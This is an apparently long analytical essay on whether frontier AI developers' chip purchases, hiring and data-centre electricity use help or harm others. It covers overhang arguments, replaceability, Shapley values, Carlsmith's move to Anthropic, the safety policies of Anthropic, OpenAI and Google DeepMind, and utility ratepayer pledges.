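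If a developer's contract leads SK Hynix to build a production line that opens in 2028, the line speeds up progress for as long as it runs, which shortens the later period that Christiano considered most valuable. A high v therefore strengthens both the case for using idle chips early and the case against paying for new factories.

Most purchases both take chips from other buyers and lead suppliers to make more. In the earlier illustration with full factories, other buyers gave up 83% of the chips and new output supplied 17%. When suppliers had years to expand, new output supplied 67%. Suppose the chips from other buyers have a payback of 0.5, the newly made ones have a payback of −0.5, and both speed up progress equally at first. The average payback is then about 0.33 with full factories and −0.17 when suppliers can expand. With full factories, the purchase breaks even if a later day is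 worth three present ones, but when suppliers can expand, it is harmful however valuable later days are.

This calculation leaves out chips that a rival AI developer would otherwise have used, though buying those chips may not speed up the field at all. The calculation also makes a purchase look less harmful to AI safety when more of the chips would otherwise have gone to phone makers and universities, even though this harms them.

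Hiring researchers may work like buying chips. Only so many physicists can already program well and want to leave physics, so a developer that hires them now leaves fewer to hire later. But students who choose AI because of the boom can add to progress for decades, as a new chip factory does.

### Does early progress compound?

The Conjecture essay argues that a small step forward today can bring catastrophe much closer, because AI progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out. In the comments, a co-author described a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment. If that investment grows by 20% a year, it reaches about $12 billion after ten years.

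Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that exponential growth doesn't increase the time saved. If all AI investment grows by 20% a year, the extra money stays the same percentage of the total. Estimating the whole speed-up only requires estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Shah noted that the "small" step in the essay's graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

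Shah's point also holds when progress accelerates, as long as its speed depends only on how advanced AI already is. A discovery worth one month puts the field where it would have been a month later, and the field stays a month ahead. The lead grows only if the discovery also brings something extra, such as investors who would otherwise never have come. It shrinks only if something else stays on its old schedule, such as the opening of new factories.

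ChatGPT probably attracted some extra investors and students to AI, which supports the essay's conclusion even though its graph doesn't. Christiano answered with the overhang argument. He admitted the question wasn't straightforward, but thought the previous ten years of AI supported his view.

The essay also objects that using up an overhang means discovering new capabilities, which is itself acceleration. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to reason in steps. The essay claims that only a small circle knew of the technique for several years, which slowed progress drastically. Christiano said instead that several people discovered it within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. If so, publicising it in 2020 would have sped up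 progress less than the essay suggests.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI proposed a stricter test. Closing an overhang early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early attracts no additional money or research. ChatGPT may meet the first condition, but it is hard to argue that it meets the second.

### What happened from 2024 to 2026

By 2026 the spending boom had caused shortages, so chip purchases had little room to grow quickly. But some of the chips available that year may have been made only because of earlier AI demand. Without ChatGPT, developers might have had more unspent money in 2026 but fewer factories making chips for them to buy.

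Growth will also have to slow eventually. AI capital spending is approaching 1% of world output, and at 70% growth a year it would pass 10% in less than five years. If the AI computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and the world as a whole kept growing at recent rates, the two companies would have all of it by about the end of 2031.

Yet AI capabilities have improved faster during the boom. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR, which also tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on the old set of tasks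 and 89 days on a revised set.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 110 days (3.6 months) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That looks slower than January's estimate of 89 days, but METR has since added harder tasks, so the difference may not be real.

#### One-off gains or lasting acceleration

The faster pace began around the time developers released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. At first this training used only a small part of developers' computing power, so they could increase it quickly without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable part of that power. It put growth in task length at about tenfold a year. Doubling every 3.6 months is the same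 rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

The gains may also be narrower than they look. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. In that data, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results implied.

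The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out more computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the change is much harder to see without the company's unreleased models.

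Progress accelerates when AI helps build better AI, but by Shah's reasoning this alone doesn't lengthen a one-month lead. The acceleration does weaken the overhang argument, which assumes that chip supply will slow developers down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed through better research labour rules out the view that chips already strictly limit progress. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could slow research later.

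#### Why the trends can't settle the argument

The payback fraction compares what happened with what would have happened without the earlier spending, which nobody can observe. Progress could be faster in 2026 than in 2023 because of reasoning models and still be slower than it would have been if developers had spent less in 2023. Likewise, faster progress after a wave of investment doesn't prove that the investment compounded.

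The effect of one release would also be too small to detect. Suppose ChatGPT brought AI forward by 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range, and half of that gain was then lost to slower progress over the next three and a half years. Progress over those years would be about 4% slower. By comparison, METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by 18% in January just because METR revised its tasks.

The years before large new chip factories open in 2028 should provide a better test of the overhang argument. If leading developers can't get enough chips to keep quadrupling their computing power, and their models then improve more slowly, earlier chip purchases probably slow later progress substantially. The effect is probably small if AI-assisted research keeps models improving at the same pace despite the shortage.

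## How a developer should count these effects

To judge whether its purchases and hiring do more good than harm, a developer must first decide which effects to count. In an ideal market, higher prices don't count, though they are the easiest effect to see. Economists have long found this confusing. In *Two Concepts of External Economies*, Scitovsky (1954) called the external economy, an older name for a beneficial externality, one of the most elusive concepts in economics. Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, thought this was still true forty years later.

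### When a higher price is a loss

*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why effects that work only through prices normally cancel out. When a price rises, sellers gain what the remaining buyers lose. Buyers who drop out because of a small rise lose little, since the product was barely worth its old price to them.

The earlier example of 100 memory wafers gives a similar result for a larger price rise. AI companies bought 10 wafers, memory makers produced two more, phone and PC makers bought eight fewer, and the price rose by 27%. If a wafer cost $1,000 before the rise, the gains and losses are roughly as follows.

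| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Phone and PC makers, on the 92 wafers they still buy | −$24,840 |
| Phone and PC makers, on the eight wafers they give up | −$1,080 |
| Memory makers | +$27,270 |
| Everyone except the AI companies | +$1,350 |

The AI companies pay $12,700 for their ten wafers. Making two of them and giving up the other eight costs everyone else about $11,350. So in an ideal market, a buyer who outbids others pays more than the others lose.

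"Ideal" here means that no single buyer or seller can set the price, supply equals demand, and prices reflect all costs and benefits. The profits must also go to people whose gains count. None of these conditions fully holds for chips or researchers.

Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that market power lets them charge well above cost. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and sells for $150. A developer's demand lets the seller raise the price to $170, so a customer who valued the chip at $160 doesn't buy it. If the seller then makes one chip fewer, society loses $60, the difference between the chip's value to that customer and its cost. While factories are full, someone else gets that chip, so this loss should matter more once there is spare capacity. In hiring, employers may have the market power. If only a few companies can offer researchers enough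 chips, they can pay researchers less than their work is worth, and another company bidding for them partly corrects the underpayment.

Waiting lists are a bigger problem in 2026. If a provider rents an H100 to a developer for $2.35 an hour and turns away a start-up that would have paid $5, the start-up loses $2.65 of value every hour. The developer doesn't pay for that loss, because the price didn't rise to reflect it.

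Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, studied price-only effects when some insurance markets are missing, so people can't buy a contract that pays out in each situation they might face. A university laboratory, for example, has few ways to insure against a doubling of GPU prices, and a student can't easily insure five years of training against a collapse in demand for it. The price swing then does real harm, because it leaves people with risks they would have paid to avoid.

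Employers also lack information about the people they hire. In one of Greenwald and Stiglitz's models, buyers know only the average quality of what is for sale, as when firms hire from a mixed pool of workers they can't tell apart. Anything that lowers the average harms the other buyers. If AI developers can identify the best new graduates through long tests and trial projects, universities choose from a weaker pool without knowing how much weaker it is. This matters less for senior researchers, because anyone can read their publications.

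Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that price changes have real effects in almost every economy, because information is never perfect and some markets are always missing. Their conclusion makes it wrong to dismiss price effects automatically, but it doesn't show that these effects are large, or even harmful.

For researchers, the largest exception is probably the loss of benefits that their old work gave other people and their pay didn't reflect. Taxes are a smaller one. If a physicist's pay rises from $100,000 to $300,000 and the government takes 35% of the increase, other people gain $70,000 a year.

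The remaining exception arises when the government can't compensate people who lose from a price change. Greenwald and Stiglitz assume it can, but note that otherwise the calculation needs weights for different people's gains and losses. Weights are needed here because no government is likely to tax memory makers' shareholders in Seoul to compensate phone buyers in Lagos. A common choice is to treat a dollar as worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A $30 rise in the price of a phone then harms a buyer who earns $2,000 a year as much as losing $900 would harm a shareholder who earns $60,000.

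### The accounting rule

A developer can combine the effects that remain with one formula:

net external effect = sum over activities of (change in the activity caused by the decision) × (external benefit per unit of the activity)

The activities include AI research, physics, trading and phone use. The change in each is measured after prices have moved and employers have filled their vacancies, so it already accounts for displacement. External benefit again means unpaid benefit to other people, and it is negative for harmful activities. When a seller turns a customer away, the developer should also count the value the customer would have gained beyond the price.

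A developer can easily count the same loss twice. The $100,000 grant that once bought a laboratory eleven workstation GPUs now buys six. Those six cost about $45,000 more in total than they used to, which is roughly what the other five would have cost at the old price. Counting both the extra $45,000 and the research the laboratory can't do without those five GPUs would therefore count one loss twice. It is better to count only the lost research, because the $45,000 is also a gain to the seller.

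### A worked example with 100 hires

Suppose a developer hires 100 people for a year. After other employers have filled the vacancies they can, rival developers have 40 fewer people than they otherwise would, basic science has 20 fewer, finance 15 and other software companies 25. The external benefits below are invented, but their signs match the published estimates by profession.

| Field | Person-years lost | External benefit per person-year | Effect on others |
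|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 20 | +$200,000 | −$4,000,000 |
| Finance | 15 | −$50,000 | +$750,000 |
| Other software | 25 | +$20,000 | −$500,000 |
| Total outside AI | 60 | | −$3,750,000 |

AI development gains only 60 person-years, because the other 40 come from rivals. If work at the rivals is worth as much to other people as work at the hiring developer, moving those 40 makes no net difference to them. Each of the 60 added person-years must then be worth $62,500 to other people to make up for the $3.75 million.

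| Change to the example | Loss outside AI | Break-even per added person-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.75 million | $62,500 |
| A scientist's external benefit is $560,000 | $10.95 million | $182,500 |
| Science refills 15 of its 20 posts with people from software | $1.05 million | $17,500 |
| Rivals lose 70 people and every other field half as many as before | $1.88 million | $62,500 |
| All 60 come from finance | gain of $3 million | −$50,000 |

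Hiring more people from rivals makes the total loss smaller but leaves the break-even value unchanged, because AI development also gains fewer people. The fields that the other hires come from matter much more. If they all come from finance, the added AI work could harm others by up to $50,000 per person-year and the hires would still break even.

#### If rivals are less careful

The 40 people from rivals no longer cancel out if their work there had a different value. Let a be the external benefit of a person-year at the hiring developer, and r the external benefit of a person-year that rivals lose. The hires break even when

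100 × a = 40 × r + $3.75 million

If the work at rivals was harmful enough for r to be −$100,000, then a can be as low as −$2,500. The developer's own work could be slightly harmful and the hires would still do some good, by keeping people away from more harmful work at rivals.

This version will appeal to a developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals, but r is the value of the particular work that rivals give up, which can be very different from the value of their work as a whole. If the developer hires a rival's safety team, or if a rival short of staff cuts safety research first, r may be strongly positive. If r is +$500,000, the developer's own work would have to be worth $237,500 per person-year to others.

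#### If the hires speed up AI

The effect on the speed of AI progress could outweigh all the other effects. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay led to 500,000 deaths but prevented 800,000 by lowering the risk of extinction. On those invented figures, bringing advanced AI forward by an hour causes about 410 more deaths than it prevents. Even at $1 million per life, that is more than 100 times the loss outside AI.

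Halving the assumed effect on extinction risk reverses the sign of the estimated net effect, so a developer could measure exactly how many physicists it displaces and still not know whether its hiring does more good than harm. Whether a speed-up is harmful also depends on how much of the lost time is regained through later slowdowns and how valuable that later time is.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

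Developers often answer such calculations by saying that someone else would build the same models. Glover discusses a scientist who uses this excuse to take a job developing chemical weapons (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay). The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says truthfully that another scientist would otherwise take the job.

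MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, develops the reasoning behind the excuse. A worker adds only the good or harm that a replacement would not have done. An engineer who joins an oil company to donate most of the salary adds nothing to climate change if another engineer would have done the same work. One who cares about the climate might even cause slightly lower emissions than the replacement would.

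For a frontier developer, this argument needs several claims to be true at once.

The replacement argument holds only if someone else would have done the same work. MacAskill's engineer fills a post that the oil company would have filled anyway, but a group that founds a company creates new posts. An order for accelerators also leads suppliers to make some chips they wouldn't otherwise have made. The argument therefore applies better to an employee than to an employer. Even for an employee, the whole chain of vacancies counts, because the replacement also leaves a job, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*.

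The replacement also has to do the same work at about the same time. If a rival would have built an equally capable model six months later, the developer is still responsible for the effects of the model arriving six months earlier.

The work a developer displaces must also be at least as dangerous as its own. The relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise have used the chips and researchers, which could be Google DeepMind or a company that only runs existing models. Developers tend instead to compare themselves with their least careful rival.

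A developer can discount effects that others would cause anyway only if its own choice doesn't influence them. Glover thinks a scientist who refuses weapons work on principle can make it slightly less respectable, and one who accepts it can't campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such influence can feed on itself, as in a run on a currency, where each seller gives others a reason to sell. Glover admits that most individuals attract little notice, unlike someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell, because investors, governments and rivals watch what it does.

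Finally, the developer's people and money must have no better use. Glover argues that the other candidates for the weapons job probably don't choose their work for its social value. If one of them takes it, the scientist who cares about social value is free to do something useful. Likewise, safety-minded founders could have worked for a government, a university or a charity.

The argument also applies to the good a developer does. If another company would have built the model, another company might also have done the safety research that went with it. A developer that discounts its harms by 90% because they would have happened anyway needs a separate reason not to discount its benefits by as much.

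MacAskill's organisation, 80,000 Hours, once stressed replaceability in its careers advice but later gave it less weight. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that people need a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors, to be confident that they have little impact because they are replaceable.

### Objections that remain even if the claims are true

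#### Complicity

Some people think it is wrong to take part in a harmful project even if refusing would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and produce more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to decline, because the work would go against his deepest commitments.

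MacAskill accepts the integrity objection for George but not for everyone. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to fund Karl Marx's research, which seems to show more integrity than resigning would have. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, made sure they ran badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Glover is less sympathetic to the objection in general, because a person who refuses to take part in order to avoid doing wrong may leave others to suffer the consequences.

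Only a developer that resembles Schindler can appeal to his case. He made his factories less productive than a replacement would have, whereas a frontier developer tries to make its models as capable as possible. MacAskill also accepts that causing harm may be worse than failing to prevent the same amount. In his example, a bombing raid that kills 100 civilians to save 101 others seems wrong. A developer could allow for this by going ahead only if the benefits exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps two to one.

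#### Many companies with the same excuse

Suppose five equal developers together cause 100 units of harm. If any one of them stopped, the other four would cause 18 of its 20 units instead. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 2 units, but these add up to only 10, so 90 units go uncounted.

Glover doubts that asking "what if everyone did that?" solves the problem. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the action fully. On that view, the scientist should ask what would happen if everyone with an equally capable replacement took the job, and the answer is still that it would make no difference.

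Glover is firmer about harms that are real but too small to notice. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of 100 plates. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A chip order that cut the world's phone output by one in 100,000 would be just as hard to notice, but with about a billion phones sold a year, it would leave roughly 10,000 people without one. This principle doesn't cover the 90 units above, because that harm would happen even if any one developer dropped out.

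Only a joint decision can remove those 90 units, so a developer that sincerely relies on the excuse should want an agreement that would make it untrue.

#### Self-serving judgement

A company's owners and staff gain from believing that its harms would have happened anyway. MacAskill also warns that people who take a high-paying job for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. In the hiring example, changing one assumption about rivals lowered the break-even value from $62,500 to below zero, and the developer is usually the one making that assumption.

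Even honest founders can overestimate the good their company would do. Suppose ten groups each consider starting a frontier developer, and each company would do slight harm, scored as −10 on some scale. The groups make independent, unbiased estimates of this effect, with a standard deviation of 20. Each group then has about a 31% chance of concluding that its company would do good, and the chance that at least one group does so is over 97%. The groups that go ahead tend to be those that were too optimistic, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

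### Marginal effects and shared credit

The five developers' missing 90 units come from counting each one's marginal effect separately. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for using the Shapley value instead when several actors produce a result together. An actor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the actors join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The values always sum to the total, and actors who contribute equally get equal shares (EA Forum, *Shapley values*).

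Suppose one frontier developer alone does 10 units of harm by speeding up AI. A second adds only 2 more, because the two compete for the same chips and researchers. But the two could also agree on a safety standard that does 10 units of good only if both adopt it.

| Active developers | Harm | Benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Both | 12 | 10 | −2 |

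When both developers are active, each can correctly say that the world would be 8 units worse off without it, but the world would be 2 units better off with neither. The Shapley value averages a developer's effect if it comes first (−10) and if it comes second (+8), which gives −1 for each developer and −2 in total.

If a developer closed because its Shapley value was negative, the other would carry on alone and the net effect would worsen from −2 to −10. The marginal effect is the right measure for a decision that one company makes alone. The Shapley value is more useful for sharing out responsibility, such as deciding who should pay for the damage. Whether both developers should stop together depends on their total effect.

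Not everyone would accept this division. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, agree that marginal counting can fail, particularly when a benefit appears only after enough people have contributed. But they think the Shapley value needs more information than anyone has. Five developers can be active in 32 combinations, and the calculation needs a value for each, including those without OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

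### The dispute over Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk that AI systems seize power, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he candidly discusses whether the company does more good than harm.

Carlsmith thinks the good Anthropic does currently outweighs the harm. He counts as good the work that frontier companies are especially well placed to do and that he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do, including safety research on the most capable models, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, good industry norms, and support for the right regulation. The harm is Anthropic's marginal role in intensifying the race, speeding up AI and adding to risky deployment. He also feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines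 it without Anthropic.

Anthropic's marginal effect depends on what would replace the company. Carlsmith points out that an estimate must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. If its safety researchers would have worked for governments, charities or other developers, much of their research might have happened anyway. He also distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would badly hurt its business.

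Critics who judge Anthropic harmful on balance say it sped up the race, drew safety-minded people into building more capable models, and falsely reassured the public that someone responsible was in charge. Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be racing if Anthropic didn't exist, perhaps with less safety research and more resistance to regulation.

The two sides are often judging different decisions. Founding Anthropic added a competitor to a small field, while closing it now would leave many of its chips and staff to other companies. Someone can therefore consistently believe that founding the company was a mistake and that closing it today would also be a mistake. Carlsmith's judgement about 2025 also needs updating. METR found that Anthropic's research has sped up since then, so the company probably contributes more to the speed of AI progress than it did.

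#### One employee's effect

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic does good overall. By default, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But the employee's particular work can outweigh that harm. If a company does 100 units of harm, an employee who makes it 1% more effective adds 1 unit, but if their safety work also prevents 3 units, they do 2 units of good overall.

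Applying this to one employee requires comparing the 3 units with what the next candidate would have prevented and with what the employee could have done elsewhere. Carlsmith believes he is especially well suited to the work on Claude's character. He says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't explain his reasoning on that point.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem. Concentrating these people in one company could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company.

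#### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

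He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do so anyway. An enforced agreement would remove that justification, so he supports one. Some competitors say they would carry on regardless, so he rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop now in order to act as it wants everyone to act.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post wrote that it reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The commenter argued that he had ignored the option of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. It is fair to ask whether that would be a better use of his time. But his doubts don't contradict his decision to work at Anthropic, since a person can think that a race should not exist and still expect to make it slightly safer from inside.

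### Deciding when the sign is uncertain

A developer that can't tell whether its effect is good or bad can still find out which assumptions determine the answer. In the table of variations, the break-even value ran from −$50,000 to $182,500 per added person-year. If the developer is confident that its work brings others at least $200,000, the hires pass in every case. If its estimate runs from −$300,000 to +$500,000, it won't be able to tell whether they pass even with better data on vacancies in physics departments. It should instead study the largest uncertainty, which is probably the effect on the speed and safety of AI.

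The developer can also work out how confident it needs to be before going ahead. If a project would bring other people either a gain of $10 million or a loss of $20 million, the chance of a gain has to exceed two-thirds. At 60%, the expected result is a loss of $2 million, so the developer shouldn't go ahead. A review that reliably predicted the outcome would be worth up to $6 million, because the developer could then proceed only if the project would bring a gain.

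No real review is that reliable, since an outside reviewer, like the developer, can't observe what would have happened otherwise. But a reviewer who owns no shares in the developer can check whether the developer discounts harms and benefits in the same way, and whether the rival it compares itself with is really next in the queue for its chips. Some of the facts are easy to collect. 80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A developer could also ask its recruits which offers they turned down, then check a year later whether their old employers had replaced them.

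The reviewer should see the break-even values before the project starts, because a company that has already spent billions has a reason to change them. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. The post doesn't name the conditions that would make dropping out the right decision, and another commenter asked him what they are.

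## What developers, funders and governments do about these effects

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish rules for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to train or release. The rules address severe harms that the models could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They don't cover effects on phone buyers or university departments, and they only partly cover the pace of AI progress.

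### What the safety policies count

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The list of required contents doesn't include chip purchases, hiring or fundraising.

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend points to further acceleration. A doubling that came from more staff or computing power wouldn't qualify, although developers speed up the field by hiring and buying chips. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In July the company clarified that steady progress would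 not cross the threshold, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, which is close to this threshold. Crossing it would commit Anthropic to tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Anthropic would have to slow down only if one of its promises about rivals applied.

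#### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version required it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

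The current promises cover three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold, and clearly no rival is close | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument | to match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
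| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic can also defend a risky decision with a "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must also compare its models with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

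These rules offer some protection against self-serving judgement. But if Anthropic's purchases and releases lead rivals to spend more, Anthropic helped to cause some of the risk from the rivals' models, and the word "unavoidably" is wrong for that part because it was avoidable. The required analysis does not include an estimate of how large this effect is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good unless other developers adopt them too. Both frameworks had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research but didn't deal with chip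 markets or recruitment.

### Electricity bills

Several developers have agreed to pay for their effect on the electricity market. The Allegheny Front's *PA electric utility agrees to limit data center costs* explains that a data centre can raise household bills in two ways. It may need new power lines and substations, whose cost utilities often spread across all customers, and it adds to demand, which pushes up the market price.

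The price effect is easiest to see at PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a later year. Every plant in an area gets the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the price of the whole supply. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in one auction to $269.92 in the next. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that it reached a cap of $325 in July 2026. PJM calculated that it would have been about $555 without the cap.

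PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Phillips notes that this figure was preliminary and that customers with hedged supplies don't pay the auction price. In the first half of 2026, data centres' effect on these auctions added $11.11, or about 11%, to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour (Monitoring Analytics, 2026, *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE*). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $10 a month more if its supplier passed on the whole increase.

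These prices partly reflect data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for forecast demand. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the large data centres announced for 2026 might never materialise. In November the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). OpenAI's 900,000 wafers raised a similar problem, because demand can affect prices now even if it never arrives.

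Data centres can also make electricity cheaper. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that rates should fall when a utility's sales grow more than its costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average cost of 10 cents each, and a data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving the data centre adds $100 million to the utility's yearly costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents, but if it adds $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. Even when the average cost falls, customers' rates may not, because some utilities calculate new rates from updated costs and old sales figures.

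#### What the companies promised

Microsoft and OpenAI made promises about electricity costs in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft said it would be unfair and politically unrealistic for such profitable companies to ask the public to pay. Anthropic made its own promise on 11 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). It set out the terms in *Covering electricity price increases*.

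In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the terms, which include paying for power and equipment brought online for the companies even if they don't use the electricity. This protects other customers if the AI boom ends.

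| | Microsoft | Anthropic | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and substations | pays for the improvements it needs, and asks regulators to set its rates high enough | pays 100% of connection upgrades through its monthly charges | pays for all the upgrades its data centres require |
| Market prices | contracts in advance for the power it will use | adds new supply, or covers the price rise | builds, brings or buys new supply |
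| Who measures | utilities and state regulators | Anthropic, with utilities and outside experts | no stated method |

Anthropic's promise on market electricity prices is unusual because it covers an effect that reaches other customers only through higher prices. Most of what those customers lose goes to the owners of power plants.

Anthropic's firm promise applies only to data centres it develops with partners. For space it leases in existing data centres, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects. The company owns very little of the hardware it uses, so much of its demand may fall outside the promise. It wasn't among the seven companies that signed at the White House in March, though some of its landlords were.

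#### What they have paid

By July, more than 200 other utilities, data centre developers, cooperatives and states had joined the pledge, according to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). The document lists benefits such as at least $1.4 billion for one Indiana utility's customers over 15 years. Most of the published figures are projections, and Anthropic gave no sums when it made its promise.

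A Google data centre in Monrovia, Indiana, shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept its promises. IPM's *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (2026) reports that Google will pay $32.3 million for its direct connection, while the utility, AES Indiana, will recover another $73.8 million for network upgrades through customers' future rates. An analyst for the state's consumer advocate testified that the grid wouldn't need the upgrades without the data centre, but Google says it is paying for any new infrastructure the data centre requires.

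AES replies that the upgrades benefit everyone and that Google's payments will save other customers about $770 million over the contract. If that estimate is even roughly right, those customers will benefit overall. But outsiders can't fully check it, because the published agreements leave out many dollar amounts and rates. The pledge, as quoted by the American Public Power Association, covers only "adequate" network upgrade costs, so its wording doesn't settle the matter either.

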